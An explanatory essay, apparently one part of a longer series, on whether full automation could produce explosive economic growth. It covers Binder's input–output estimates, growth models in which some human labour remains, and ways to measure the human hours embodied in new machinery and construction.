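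The 1.4% share depends partly on assumptions, since the 2017 tables have no separate sector for humanoid robots. Binder builds one by taking a weighted average of the inputs of four existing sectors: machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%). The robots' share would be larger if they cost more than $30,000 each or could replace fewer than four workers. But even if it were several times larger, it would still be well below construction's share.

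Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives another measure of how little one closed loop can achieve. A sector's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including what it supplies indirectly through other industries. This is about 29 days for machine tools, 18 for iron and steel, and 10 for computing. If everything else were free, the stock of machine tools could therefore double in about three weeks. The economy as a whole would need about seven months under the same assumptions, because it must also build everything else that machine tools depend on.

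Machine tools can therefore multiply rapidly by making one another, as in Lowe's seed-corn comparison, but their own reproduction is not what limits growth.

### Faster methods of production

All the results so far assume that each sector keeps its 2017 production methods, with robots in place of people. Binder considers this assumption conservative because firms chose those methods to suit human workers and human wages. In Part 3, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it reorganised production using methods that exist or have existed. The central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means the economy doubles every four to eight months.

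Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, staff lunches and drivers' cabs. Doing this and cutting construction times to the fastest that builders have demonstrated gives a growth rate of 0.88. Three further changes raise the rate to 1.28: running the average plant as well as the best plants are run, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more robot labour and less specialised machinery.

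Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment makes sense because a machine built to last 30 years would spend nearly all its life as a negligible part of an economy that doubles every year. How much cheaper it could be is much less certain. One version of the calculation gives a growth rate of 1.41, but its limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

Part 3 also finds that the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if labour had been free. Since then, industry has mostly saved labour by adding machinery. A modern steel mill might employ five people where an older one employed fifty, but it needs more equipment for each ton of steel. Ordinary automation can therefore reduce residual human labour while making industry slower to copy itself. The extra equipment was worth buying while workers were expensive and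 scarce. If robots could do the work for about 8% of a worker's wage, as Binder estimates, some of the older methods would be cheaper again.

To estimate how much the old methods would help, Binder has a computer choose the best method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. If it chooses the 1972 method for aluminium, it must also use that industry's 1972 inputs of construction and legal services, so it can't combine the best parts of different decades within one industry. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives growth rates of 1.69 to 1.84. The comparison is fairly reliable for electricity and aluminium, which have hardly changed as products, but less so for machinery, where Binder has to use price indexes to compare old models with new ones.

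Electricity would still limit growth if the economy gave up fossil fuels. With today's solar panels, Part 4 puts the payback time of power generation at nearly 1.6 years, and the maximum growth rate of the whole economy falls from 1.15 to 0.48. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder therefore designs a replacement that needs to last only one year. It is a thin plastic film with a light-absorbing layer, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down.

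With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line included, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build its replacement. Allowing for the factories that make it and the time to build them, the power supply could double in about 16 days. This is an upper limit on growth from energy alone, and it depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips might constrain growth more, since their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

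None of these estimates includes making the machines smaller, which gave Feynman's Autofac much of its speed.

### Fixed recipes and hidden bottlenecks

An input–output table gives each sector a fixed recipe. Doubling steel output takes twice as much of every input, and extra of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. Real firms routinely substitute one input for another, so Binder can reasonably argue that fixed recipes underestimate growth. Almost all the changes in Part 3 speed up growth, which supports this argument.

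But a fixed recipe rules out some ways production could get harder. In the calculation, the thousandth chip plant needs as much equipment per chip as the first, even if no good sites are left. The calculation also assumes that robots and computing can replace every worker without changes to the rest of the plant, whereas the automated lines of 2026 required new conveyors, test equipment and warehouses. Binder prices the robots and data centres, but not the engineering needed to make each of thousands of processes work without people.

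The calculated growth rate also depends on how finely the economy is divided into sectors. A single "machinery" sector averages together machines that the growing economy needs and others that it doesn't. Binder finds that this averaging lowers the growth rate slightly, with a free-labour figure of 0.57 for 71 sectors and 0.61 for 398. Finer tables would probably raise it further. This suggests that averaging doesn't inflate the estimate, but a product too small to have its own sector could still be a bottleneck.

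Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. A reader of Part 1 argued that doubling their production every year might be difficult at any level of spending, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold back an economy already organised for growth, and that such an economy could build more chip plants to make up for long lead times. Binder also doubted that there would be a chip bottleneck during the transition, but acknowledged that one could be hidden within a larger sector.

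The small share only partly answers the objection. In the lunar factory studies, electronics were about 5% of the mass but caused most of the difficulty, because making them required an industry many times heavier than the chips. An input–output table includes that supporting industry, which is an advantage over measuring closure by mass. But the table uses the industry's average cost in 2017, when much of it was abroad, and can't show whether a particular supplier of chip-making machines could double its output in a year at any price.

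### Imports

Binder's equation describes an economy that doesn't trade, but the United States imports many of its machines and components. The tables record these imports along with domestic purchases, so the calculation in effect assumes that American industry could make the imported goods with the methods it uses for similar products. That assumption may be inaccurate for a type of chip or machine tool that no American firm makes.

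Binder's main reply is that industrial countries produce things in broadly similar ways. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 countries using less detailed OECD data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted, the results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The US result in these data is also 0.54. Since the countries specialise in different industries, the similarity suggests that the result doesn't depend on one country's pattern of trade. But every calculation treats imports the same way, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake common to all of them.

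Binder left China out after finding no reliable data, but expects its maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

A calculation for the whole world would avoid the problem, because the world has no imports. The assumption matters more for a single country, because even if it automated all its own factories, its growth could still depend on how many workers its foreign suppliers could hire.

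### Whether anyone would build it

Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview that September, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. This is correct as a description of the calculation, which assumes that machines have already taken over all the work. The maximum growth rate it gives therefore doesn't depend on when, or whether, that happens.

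The equation also leaves out demand. It assumes that the economy reinvests its output, but FANUC often had more capacity than orders. Binder argues that competition would motivate countries to reinvest. If two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, then after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, including any weapons it chooses to make. Binder also argues that regulation would be hard to sustain, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon become much richer than its neighbours.

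That is a plausible reason for at least one country to go ahead, though it depends on governments seeing the advantage early and on rivals failing to agree on limits. It also applies only once AI can do the work, and Binder writes that nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

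## Growth models in which some human labour remains

Binder's calculation is for an economy where machines do all the work. If they did only 95% of it, the economy might grow almost as fast, or it might stall once it ran out of people for the other 5%. Growth models can produce either outcome, depending on which goods still need human work and how easily extra machines can make up for a shortage of people.

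### A core of capital goods made without workers

Sergio Rebelo showed in *Long-Run Policy Analysis and Long-Run Growth* (1991) that an economy can grow without limit even if many of its products require a factor in fixed supply, such as land. It needs only a "core" of capital goods whose production doesn't use any such factor, directly or through suppliers. The article was about why some countries grow faster than others, and it treated workers' skills as capital that people can build up. But if the workforce is constant, human working hours are also in fixed supply, so the same reasoning applies to automation.

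In the simplest version, one industry uses machines to make more machines, and the yield per machine stays the same however many there are. Another industry combines machines with the fixed factor to make consumer goods. If a 1% increase in its machines raises its output by α%, and the number of machines grows at rate *g*, the output of consumer goods grows at α*g*.

For example, suppose the core grows at 0.5 a year, α is 0.4, and a constant number of tailors use some of the core's machines to make clothes. The number of machines doubles every 1.4 years. Clothing output grows at 0.2 a year and doubles every 3.5 years, although the tailors' work has not been automated. Machines also become steadily cheaper relative to clothes.

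Some capital goods can stay outside the core. Rebelo adds a capital good that requires the fixed factor and finds that growth continues, provided the core can be produced without that good. Looms, for instance, could still need human fitters, because the core does not depend on looms, which are not "basic" in Sraffa's sense. The condition is still strict, because it applies to the core's whole supply chain.

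If every capital good needs some of the fixed factor, the growth rate eventually falls to zero unless technology improves, even if the economy reinvests everything. Each extra machine has less of the fixed factor to work with, so it adds less output than the one before. This happens only in the very long run, and the economy could multiply many times over before the slowdown mattered.

### Robots that can replace themselves

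Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, derive a similar condition for robots, which they call self-replication. In their model, every industry combines machinery with tasks that either people or robots can do, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Long-run growth depends on the industry that supplies robot services. Once other machinery is nearly free, producing one unit of robot services must use up less than one unit of them.

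In their numerical example, the robot industry can turn each unit of human work into two units of robot services if it has unlimited machinery. Robots can then take over their own production if a unit of robot services does more than 50% as much work as a unit of human work. At 60%, putting one unit of robot services back into the industry yields 1.2 units. At 40%, it yields only 0.8, and the industry would shrink without people.

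The condition is easier to meet if extra machinery can make up for a shortage of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms cut the ratio of workers to machines by about 5%. If the elasticity in the robot industry is one or more, self-replication always holds. If it is below one, as in this example, self-replication holds only if robots are productive enough.

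Some households must also be willing to save. Suppose people value next year's consumption at 95% of this year's, and 10% of machines wear out each year. They will keep adding machines only if a dollar's worth of machines earns more than about 15 cents a year.

If self-replication fails, the robot industry still needs people, so robots become more expensive as wages rise, and automation elsewhere slows. Mookherjee and Ray find that growth can continue indefinitely if people remain essential only in some consumer industries, such as live music. Growth can therefore depend more on where the remaining human work is than on how much there is. An economy where people do a fifth of the work, all of it in concerts, could keep growing, while one where people do 1% of the work of making every capital good might not.

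### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare the effects of automating production with those of automating research. In the simplest case for production, machines can do everything that workers do. Output is *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, *B* is output per worker and *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With enough saving, the number of machines grows exponentially even if technology never improves. If *A* rises, growth accelerates.

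Trammell and Korinek also consider machines that replace workers only in making capital goods. The stock of machines still grows exponentially, as in Rebelo's model, but the output of consumer goods grows more slowly. If machines are a poor substitute for the people who make consumer goods, output of those goods grows only as fast as those people become more productive. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek report little evidence of such exponential growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

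Automating research alone has less certain effects, because new ideas have become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 26%. If machines did the research, an economy with 26% more output could pay for 26% more research. That would raise productivity by another 8%, the next round would add 3%, and the gains would keep shrinking, for a total of about 41%. Estimates for computer chips and software are much higher, enough for each round to add more than the last. Automated research could also speed up growth by finding ways to automate production.

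If machines did all the research, growth might accelerate even if production were only partly automated. In a version of the model with an elasticity of one, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α)%, where α is the share of income that goes to capital, because higher output also pays for more machines. If α is two-thirds, output rises by 3%. That pays for 3% more research, which improves technology by another 1%. If α is above two-thirds (it is now roughly one-third), each round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates while people still do some of the production work.

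### If every product needs some human work

Growth is much more limited if production needs inputs in fixed proportions and some of those inputs are human labour. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work throughout its supply chain, and machines take over all but a share *h* of it. Each unit then takes 100*h* hours, so with enough machines a constant workforce can make 1/*h* times as much as before. Output can rise at most 5-fold if *h* is 20%, and at most 20-fold (4.3 doublings) if *h* is 5%.

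This is a limit on the level of output, but growth towards it can be as fast as with full automation. Trammell and Korinek explain why with a task model based on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose machines can do 95% of tasks, and each does as much work as a person. With fewer than 19 machines per person, there aren't enough machines to do all of those tasks, so people do some of them too. An extra machine then adds as much output as an extra worker, just as it would if machines could do everything. Once there are 19 machines per person, output is 20 times what the people could produce alone, and people do only the tasks that machines can't. Beyond that point, more machines add no output in the fixed-recipe case.

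A nearly closed economy therefore behaves like a closed one for a limited time. If output doubles every year, it reaches the limit after 4.3 years when *h* is 5% and after 6.6 years when *h* is 1%. A decade of 30% annual growth would multiply output by 13.8, which a constant workforce could support if *h* fell to about 7%. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the debate by the research group Epoch AI, argues similarly that rapid but incomplete automation could cause a short surge. It also concludes that growth of 30% a year might not happen if people still had to do a quarter of tasks and machines couldn't compensate. With a fixed recipe, output could then rise only fourfold, which would take a little over five years at 30% a year.

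The calculation assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which makes a large difference to the result. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3. But their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle and everyone else's work unchanged. If the displaced workers were half the workforce and all moved to physical work, and the economy also doubled the machines used in the remaining tasks, output would be about 2.4 times its original level.

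Capital-goods industries could also recruit workers from the rest of the economy. If their share of all workers rose from 15% to 60%, they could produce four times as much as the 1/*h* limit allows. That adds two doublings, but the economy can make this shift only once and must give up some consumer goods to do so.

### How fast the human share must fall

With a fixed recipe and enough machines, output is proportional to *L*/*h*, so it grows at the growth rate of the workforce plus the rate at which *h* falls. If the workforce is constant, output can keep growing at rate *g* only if the human share, *h*, keeps falling at rate *g*.

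Going from 90% to 95% automated adds as much growth as going from 98% to 99%, since both halve the work left for people. For an economy to double every year, starting with people doing 10% of the work, that share would have to fall to 5%, then 2.5%, and to about 0.01% after ten years. Each step is smaller in percentage points but may not be easier, because the remaining tasks are likely to be the ones that engineers found hardest to automate.

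Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern when machines can partly compensate for missing human work. Output grows exponentially if the economy automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output can grow about 1.4 times as fast as the share of tasks done by humans falls, if there are enough machines.

Growth forecasts therefore depend heavily on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry and eventually do every task, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. If people must always do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people become more productive,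 which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation arrives too late even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which has 13% growth by 2040, and predicts growth of at least 30% by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both sides agree that bottlenecks exist, and much of their dispute is about how long they will last.

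### If machines can make up for missing workers

A fixed recipe has an elasticity of substitution of zero. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity or CES production function, covers the other cases:

*Y* = *A*[*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight on machines, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Suppose the number of workers stays constant while the number of machines grows.

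If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so *K*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. Output approaches a ceiling that depends only on the number of workers. If σ is above one, ρ is positive, and *aK*^ρ eventually dwarfs the workers' term. Output per machine falls as machines multiply, but only to a floor of *A* × *a*^(1/ρ). If the economy reinvests a share *s* of output, and a fraction *d* of machines wears out each year, the growth rate approaches

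*g* = *s* × *A* × *a*^(σ/(σ − 1)) − *d*

Growth can continue forever if this is positive. The table uses the invented values *A* = 1, *a* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.05, so one machine and one worker together can make one new machine a year.

| Elasticity σ | Lowest output per machine | Long-run growth if the economy reinvests 25% | Long-run growth if it reinvests 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Stops | Stops |
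| 1 | 0 | Stops | Stops |
| 1.25 | 0.08 | Stops | Stops |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

At an elasticity of substitution between machines and people of 2, growth continues even though people still do some of the work, and their share of income falls towards zero. At 1.25, machines are such poor substitutes for people that even reinvesting half of output doesn't make up for wear on the machines. An elasticity above one therefore sustains growth only if saving and productivity are high enough.

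An elasticity of substitution between human labour and machines of exactly one is the borderline case. Without technical progress, growth eventually stops, but this can take so long that the limit hardly matters. If human work accounts for a constant share *h* of costs, output per machine falls in proportion to *K*^(−*h*), so it halves after 1/*h* doublings of the machine stock.

| Human share | Fixed recipe: doublings of output before growth stops | Elasticity of one: doublings of machines before output per machine halves |
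|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 |

With a 5% human share, the machine stock could grow a million-fold before output per machine halved. Depending on the elasticity of substitution between machines and human labour, a 95% automated economy could be almost indistinguishable from a closed one, or could stop growing after 4.3 doublings.

The required saving may be hard to find partway through automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that automation can reduce wages, and so reduce some of the savings that pay for more automation. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for continued automation without workers' savings. Suppose an economy earns $100 billion and further automation costs $25 billion. If owners save half their income and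 workers save a tenth, owners must earn at least $50 billion to pay for it alone. Edhan and Hellman find that shifting income towards owners can help finance automation even if that automation slightly reduces total output.

Current evidence points to an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3 for capital and labour, and newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this fall if computers were a poor substitute for everything else.

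But these estimates come from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks, so they are weaker evidence about a robot that could do nearly all of them. Jones and Tonetti treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task. The low elasticity in their model is between tasks, so faster welding can't make up for missing inspections. The question for capital goods is therefore which tasks machines can't do at a reasonable cost.

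### Which kinds of work set the limit

The fixed-recipe limit fits work that every unit of output needs and that only people can do. For example, the law might require a human engineer to approve each new building, or a robot maker might need people to route the cables in every robot. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) quotes the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of such bottlenecks. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the supply of the task or the value of a little more of it. The paper assumes that some physical tasks meet this definition. Jones and Tonetti likewise expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings for at least several decades. But builders of new factories could choose designs that robots can wire, so an old building's requirements may not apply to the capital goods that matter for growth.

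Work that robots do slowly is closer to the substitutable case. UBTECH's humanoids stacked boxes at 30 to 50% of human efficiency, so two or three of them could replace one person. The limit is then the cost of the robots. But if people must supervise the robots, the fixed-recipe limit applies again unless each supervisor can watch more and more of them.

Design and programming fit neither case, because the hours depend on the number of designs rather than robots. As with the labour of setting up a production line, the hours per robot fall automatically as output grows. They would stop falling only if companies introduced new designs as fast as they increased production.

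Human labour can also become easier to replace over time. A factory that loses its inspectors tomorrow may have to stop, but over several years it can install cameras or redesign the product so that it needs less inspection. Labour shortages encourage these changes by raising wages. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine can do a job at some cost, wages in a growing economy will eventually rise enough to make using the machine worthwhile. This doesn't apply to work that the law reserves for people or that no machine can do.

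### The bottleneck objection

Some critics of the industrial explosion cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a program can spread 95% of its work over many processors but must do the other 5% in sequence, it can never run more than 20 times faster. The arithmetic is the same as for the 1/*h* limit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar argument about weak links, the tasks that limit total output, and concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of them.

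In an economy, unlike in the computer program, workers who lose automated jobs can move to the remaining ones. This lets output rise 20-fold when humans still do 5% of the work, instead of staying near its original level. The increase is smaller if few people can do the remaining work. Suppose electricians do 2% of the work and none of it is automated. If a fifth of the workforce could retrain as electricians, output could rise 10-fold. If the number of electricians could not grow, output could not rise at all with a fixed recipe. Retraining also takes time, which matters if the stock of machines doubles every year.

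Moving workers doesn't create land, energy or raw materials, and these could become expensive as labour becomes cheap. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), discussing Jones's argument, argues that AI won't create more land or natural resources, so physical goods will remain scarce even if software costs nothing.

Trammell and Korinek think limited natural resources are unlikely to prevent rapid growth in the foreseeable future. Resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. In their model with an elasticity of substitution of one and a 5% resource share, full automation would make long-run growth 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. Technical progress of 1% a year would then raise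 output by about 20% a year. This result depends on other inputs being able to replace resources. If they can't, the resource share will rise, and growth will eventually depend on using resources more efficiently.

An input's small share of income is therefore only weak evidence that it won't limit growth, since an input can be cheap today and still be essential. Estimates of how much is available are more informative. Epoch AI estimates that energy use could expand about 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. That allows about ten doublings of energy use and 6.6 of land use, so an economy that doubles every year would reach these limits in about ten and seven years respectively if efficiency did not improve.

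Slow projects such as mines need not stop growth either. If a mine takes three years to build, a company can start eight mines today to be ready for an economy that will be eight times as large by then. But it must commit the money and machines well in advance, which slows growth, as in Binder's calculation with construction delays.

On these figures, human work would usually limit growth before urban land or energy did. With a fixed recipe and a constant workforce, the human share would have to fall to 1% to allow as much growth as urban land does, and to 0.1% to allow as much as energy does.

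## Measuring the human labour left in new capital goods

No statistical office publishes the human share of the work that goes into capital goods, but existing data allow a rough estimate. The most direct measure would be an index of the total human hours in a fixed basket of new machines and buildings. Someone would have to construct it from several sets of official tables by choosing the basket, finding the direct hours per unit of output in each industry, tracing those hours through the supply chain, correcting for price changes, and repeating the calculation each year.

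### Choosing the basket

The simplest basket is whatever firms invest in. The United States already has the necessary breakdown because its job forecasts depend on it. *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, describes how the bureau divides business spending on equipment among products and separates the manufacturer's share of each price from the dealer's and the shipper's. If a dealer sells a lathe for $100,000 and keeps $15,000, the basket should contain $85,000 of machine tools and $15,000 of wholesale trade, because the two industries use different amounts of labour per dollar.

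Actual investment includes many things that do little to produce more machines, such as shops and company cars. The alternative basket is the new capital in Binder's fastest-growing economy, which fits the question better but exists only in a model. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives construction roughly half the weight in that economy's capital, so about half of this basket would be buildings and other structures.

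### Tracing hours through the supply chain

One formula gives the total human labour in every product at once:

*t* = *l*(*I* − *A* − *D*)^(−1)

- *t* lists the total human hours per unit of each product.
- *l* lists the direct hours per unit of each industry's output.
- *A* and *D* are the inputs used up and the replacements for worn-out equipment and buildings, as in Binder's growth equation.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.
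- The power of −1 means the inverse of the matrix, which is the equivalent of dividing by it.

For example, suppose making $1,000 of machines takes 6 hours of direct work and uses up $100 of machines and $400 of materials, including replacements for worn-out equipment. Suppose making $1,000 of materials takes 5 hours of direct work and uses up $100 of machines and $200 of materials. The formula gives totals of 10 hours for the machines and 7.5 for the materials. The 10 hours consist of 6 at the machine builder, 1 in the machines it uses up (a tenth of 10) and 3 in the materials (two-fifths of 7.5).

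The inverse adds up the labour at every stage of the supply chain. For the machines, this is 6 hours at the builder, 2.6 at its suppliers, 0.9 at their suppliers, 0.3 one step further back, and so on.

The fastest-growing mix makes it easy to count hours twice, because it lists everything the economy produces, including goods it uses up. Suppose the example economy makes $100,000 of machines and $50,000 of materials in a year. It uses up all the materials and $15,000 of the machines, leaving $85,000 of new machines. At 10 hours per $1,000, these contain 850 hours of work. The direct hours in the two industries also add up to 850 (600 + 250). But applying the *total* hours to all $150,000 of output would give 1,375, which counts the materials workers once in the materials and again in the machines.

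### Correcting for prices

Input–output tables are in dollars, so a change in prices can look like a change in labour. If the price of a machine rises from $100,000 to $125,000 and it still takes 1,000 hours to make, the labour per $1,000 of machine falls from 10 hours to 8. The Federal Highway Administration's *Employment Impacts of Highway Infrastructure Investment* warns of this effect in road building, where higher wages and material prices reduce the number of jobs that each $1 billion supports.

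Falling prices cause the opposite error, which matters more here because automation should make machines cheaper. Suppose a firm buys $500,000 of robots, at 10 hours per $1,000, and $500,000 of buildings, at 20 hours per $1,000, for a total of 15,000 hours. If automation then cuts both the price of the robots and the hours in them by 90%, the same purchases take 10,500 hours, or 30% less. But they now cost only $550,000, so the hours per $1,000 rise from 15 to about 19, because most of the spending is now on buildings, which take more hours per dollar.

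The index should therefore follow the same physical goods from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has produced versions of its tables in constant 2017 dollars, which remove most of the effect of price changes. The remaining errors come from the price indexes, which are least reliable for products that change quickly. If a new machine costs 20% more and does twice as much, statisticians who miss the improvement will record a higher price instead of higher output. The index would then overstate the hours per unit.

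### US figures for machinery and construction

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment requirements tables come closest to this index, although they count jobs instead of hours and leave out wear on machines and buildings. The bureau's formula also has a matrix called *D*, but it records which industries make each product. In February 2026 the bureau withdrew all of these tables because they might contain an error from the source data. It planned to publish updated ones with its next employment projections.

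The Economic Policy Institute's estimates include wear and use the tables for 1997–2016. Industrial machinery here means machines for particular industries, such as food processing or chip-making. The last column is based on an assumed 2,000 hours of work per job per year.

| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million | Total jobs | Total hours per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
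| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 7.21 | 14.4 |
| Metalworking machinery | 4.36 | 4.70 | 9.06 | 18.1 |
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 10.25 | 20.5 |

The institute assumes that 60% of replacement investment goes to equipment and 40% to structures. A $1 million basket with that split, and the equipment divided equally between the two kinds of machinery, would take 9.0 years of full-time work, or about 18,000 hours. If construction made up half the basket, as in the fastest-growing economy, it would take 9.2 years. The choice of basket makes little difference to the starting level of labour, though it could affect the trend if one industry automated much faster than the others.

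Construction firms' own staff do 24% of the work in the first basket and 30% in the second. If machines did all the work in machinery plants and at every supplier, but construction firms did not automate, the index would still be at about a quarter of its starting level.

Wear on machines and buildings accounts for a modest part of the total. In 2003 the Economic Policy Institute listed it separately, at about 7% of the direct and supplier jobs for metalworking machinery and 13% for construction. Binder's *D*, which uses official depreciation rates, would give a better estimate than the institute's figure, which comes from capital income. Both measures include more than physical wear. Binder notes that much of official depreciation is obsolescence, the value a machine loses because a better one exists.

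### The trend since 1987

Direct hours per unit of output are available for every year. The table shows the inverse of two Bureau of Labor Statistics series on output per hour, one for industrial machinery, from *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, and one for metalworking machinery. In both rows, 2017 is 100.

| Direct hours per unit | 1987 | 2000 | 2011 | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
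| Industrial machinery | 154 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 108 | 133 |
| Metalworking machinery | 178 | 142 | 108 | 100 | 90 | 105 |

Between 1987 and 2011, labour hours per unit fell by 47% in industrial machinery and 40% in metalworking machinery. Since then, they have risen by 65% in industrial machinery and hardly changed in metalworking machinery. If nothing else in the first basket had changed, the changes in these two series would have raised its total hours by about 4% from 2017 to 2024.

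Part of the increase probably comes from weak output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* shows that output across all machinery was 10% lower in 2025 than in 2017, while the bureau's *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* shows that hours were only 4% lower. Each unit therefore took about 7% more hours. A firm that loses a tenth of its orders still needs most of its designers and managers. Price indexes that miss improvements in the machines could also explain some of the increase.

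Output per hour across all machinery manufacturing rose by 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after three years of decline. So by 2025 there was no sign of an unusual fall in the human work needed to make American machinery.

The latest forecasts imply a slow decline in the labour needed per unit of construction output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the industry's output to grow by 1.2% a year from 2025 to 2035 and its employment by 0.5%. Jobs per unit of output would therefore fall by about 7% over the decade, compared with 18% for metalworking machinery and 11% for a group of machinery makers that includes industrial machinery. The ratio of supplier jobs to construction jobs seems fairly stable. The Economic Policy Institute counted 95 supplier jobs per 100 construction jobs in 2003 and 88 in its later estimates.

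An industry's total hours are a poor substitute for hours per unit because they also fall when the industry produces less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing*, makers of metalworking machinery worked 304 million hours in 2024, down from 638 million in 1997. The productivity series implies that their output fell by about 32% and their hours per unit by 30%, so slightly more than half of the decline in total hours came from lower output.

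### Telling a break from ordinary progress

Hours per unit also fall because of better tools, simpler designs and longer production runs, as they did for most of the period after 1987. A lasting fall much faster than before would be the sign of something new. The speed matters because, with a fixed recipe and a constant workforce, output can grow only as fast as hours per unit fall.

As a baseline, the official forecasts imply that jobs per unit of metalworking machinery will fall by about 1.9% a year until 2035. A sustained fall of 10% a year would be about five times as fast.

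A single year's figure cannot establish a break in the trend. Output per hour in metalworking machinery grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, but the annual changes had a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Even a two-year change can be misleading. Output per hour rose by 24% from 2019 to 2021, which could easily have been mistaken for the start of rapid automation, but nearly three-quarters of the gain had disappeared by 2023. Output per hour in industrial machinery fell by 7% from 2019 to 2021, which would have been a reason for doubt at the time.

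Requiring a break to last at least three years and to appear in several industries would prevent most false alarms but would also delay the answer. A large enough change, such as hours per unit halving in a year, would be obvious sooner. The largest one-year fall in the metalworking series since 1987 is 13%.

### Work that disappears from the tables

Imports can make the index fall even when human work has risen. Suppose a machine builder buys castings that take an American foundry 10 hours to make, then switches to imported ones that take 20 hours. The true total rises by 10 hours, but a table limited to domestic employment shows a fall of 10. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Requirements Matrix*, covering 1997–2014, also had versions without this limit, which treat imports as if American workers had made them and so would show no change. Comparing the two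 kinds of table indicates how much imports matter, but both miss the 10-hour rise in this example.

The solution is a multi-country table, with a row and a column for each industry in each country. With 45 industries in 18 countries, *A* would be 810 by 810, and *l* would need hours for all 810 industries. The OECD publishes suitable tables, which Binder used to compare countries. But 45 industries are too few to separate machine tools from farm tractors, and the data Binder used from the 2023 edition were for 2018. A practical compromise would be to use detailed national tables for domestic work and the OECD tables for imports.

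Work can also move between firms in the same country. Machine shops, which cut parts to order for other companies, worked 503 million hours in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, far more than the makers of metalworking machinery worked in 2024. If a machine builder sends its turning work to a machine shop, its own hours per unit fall, even though a machinist elsewhere is doing the same job. The same happens if it replaces employees with agency workers or maintenance contractors. The total-hours formula should include these workers' hours as supplier labour, but only after the tables record the new purchases.

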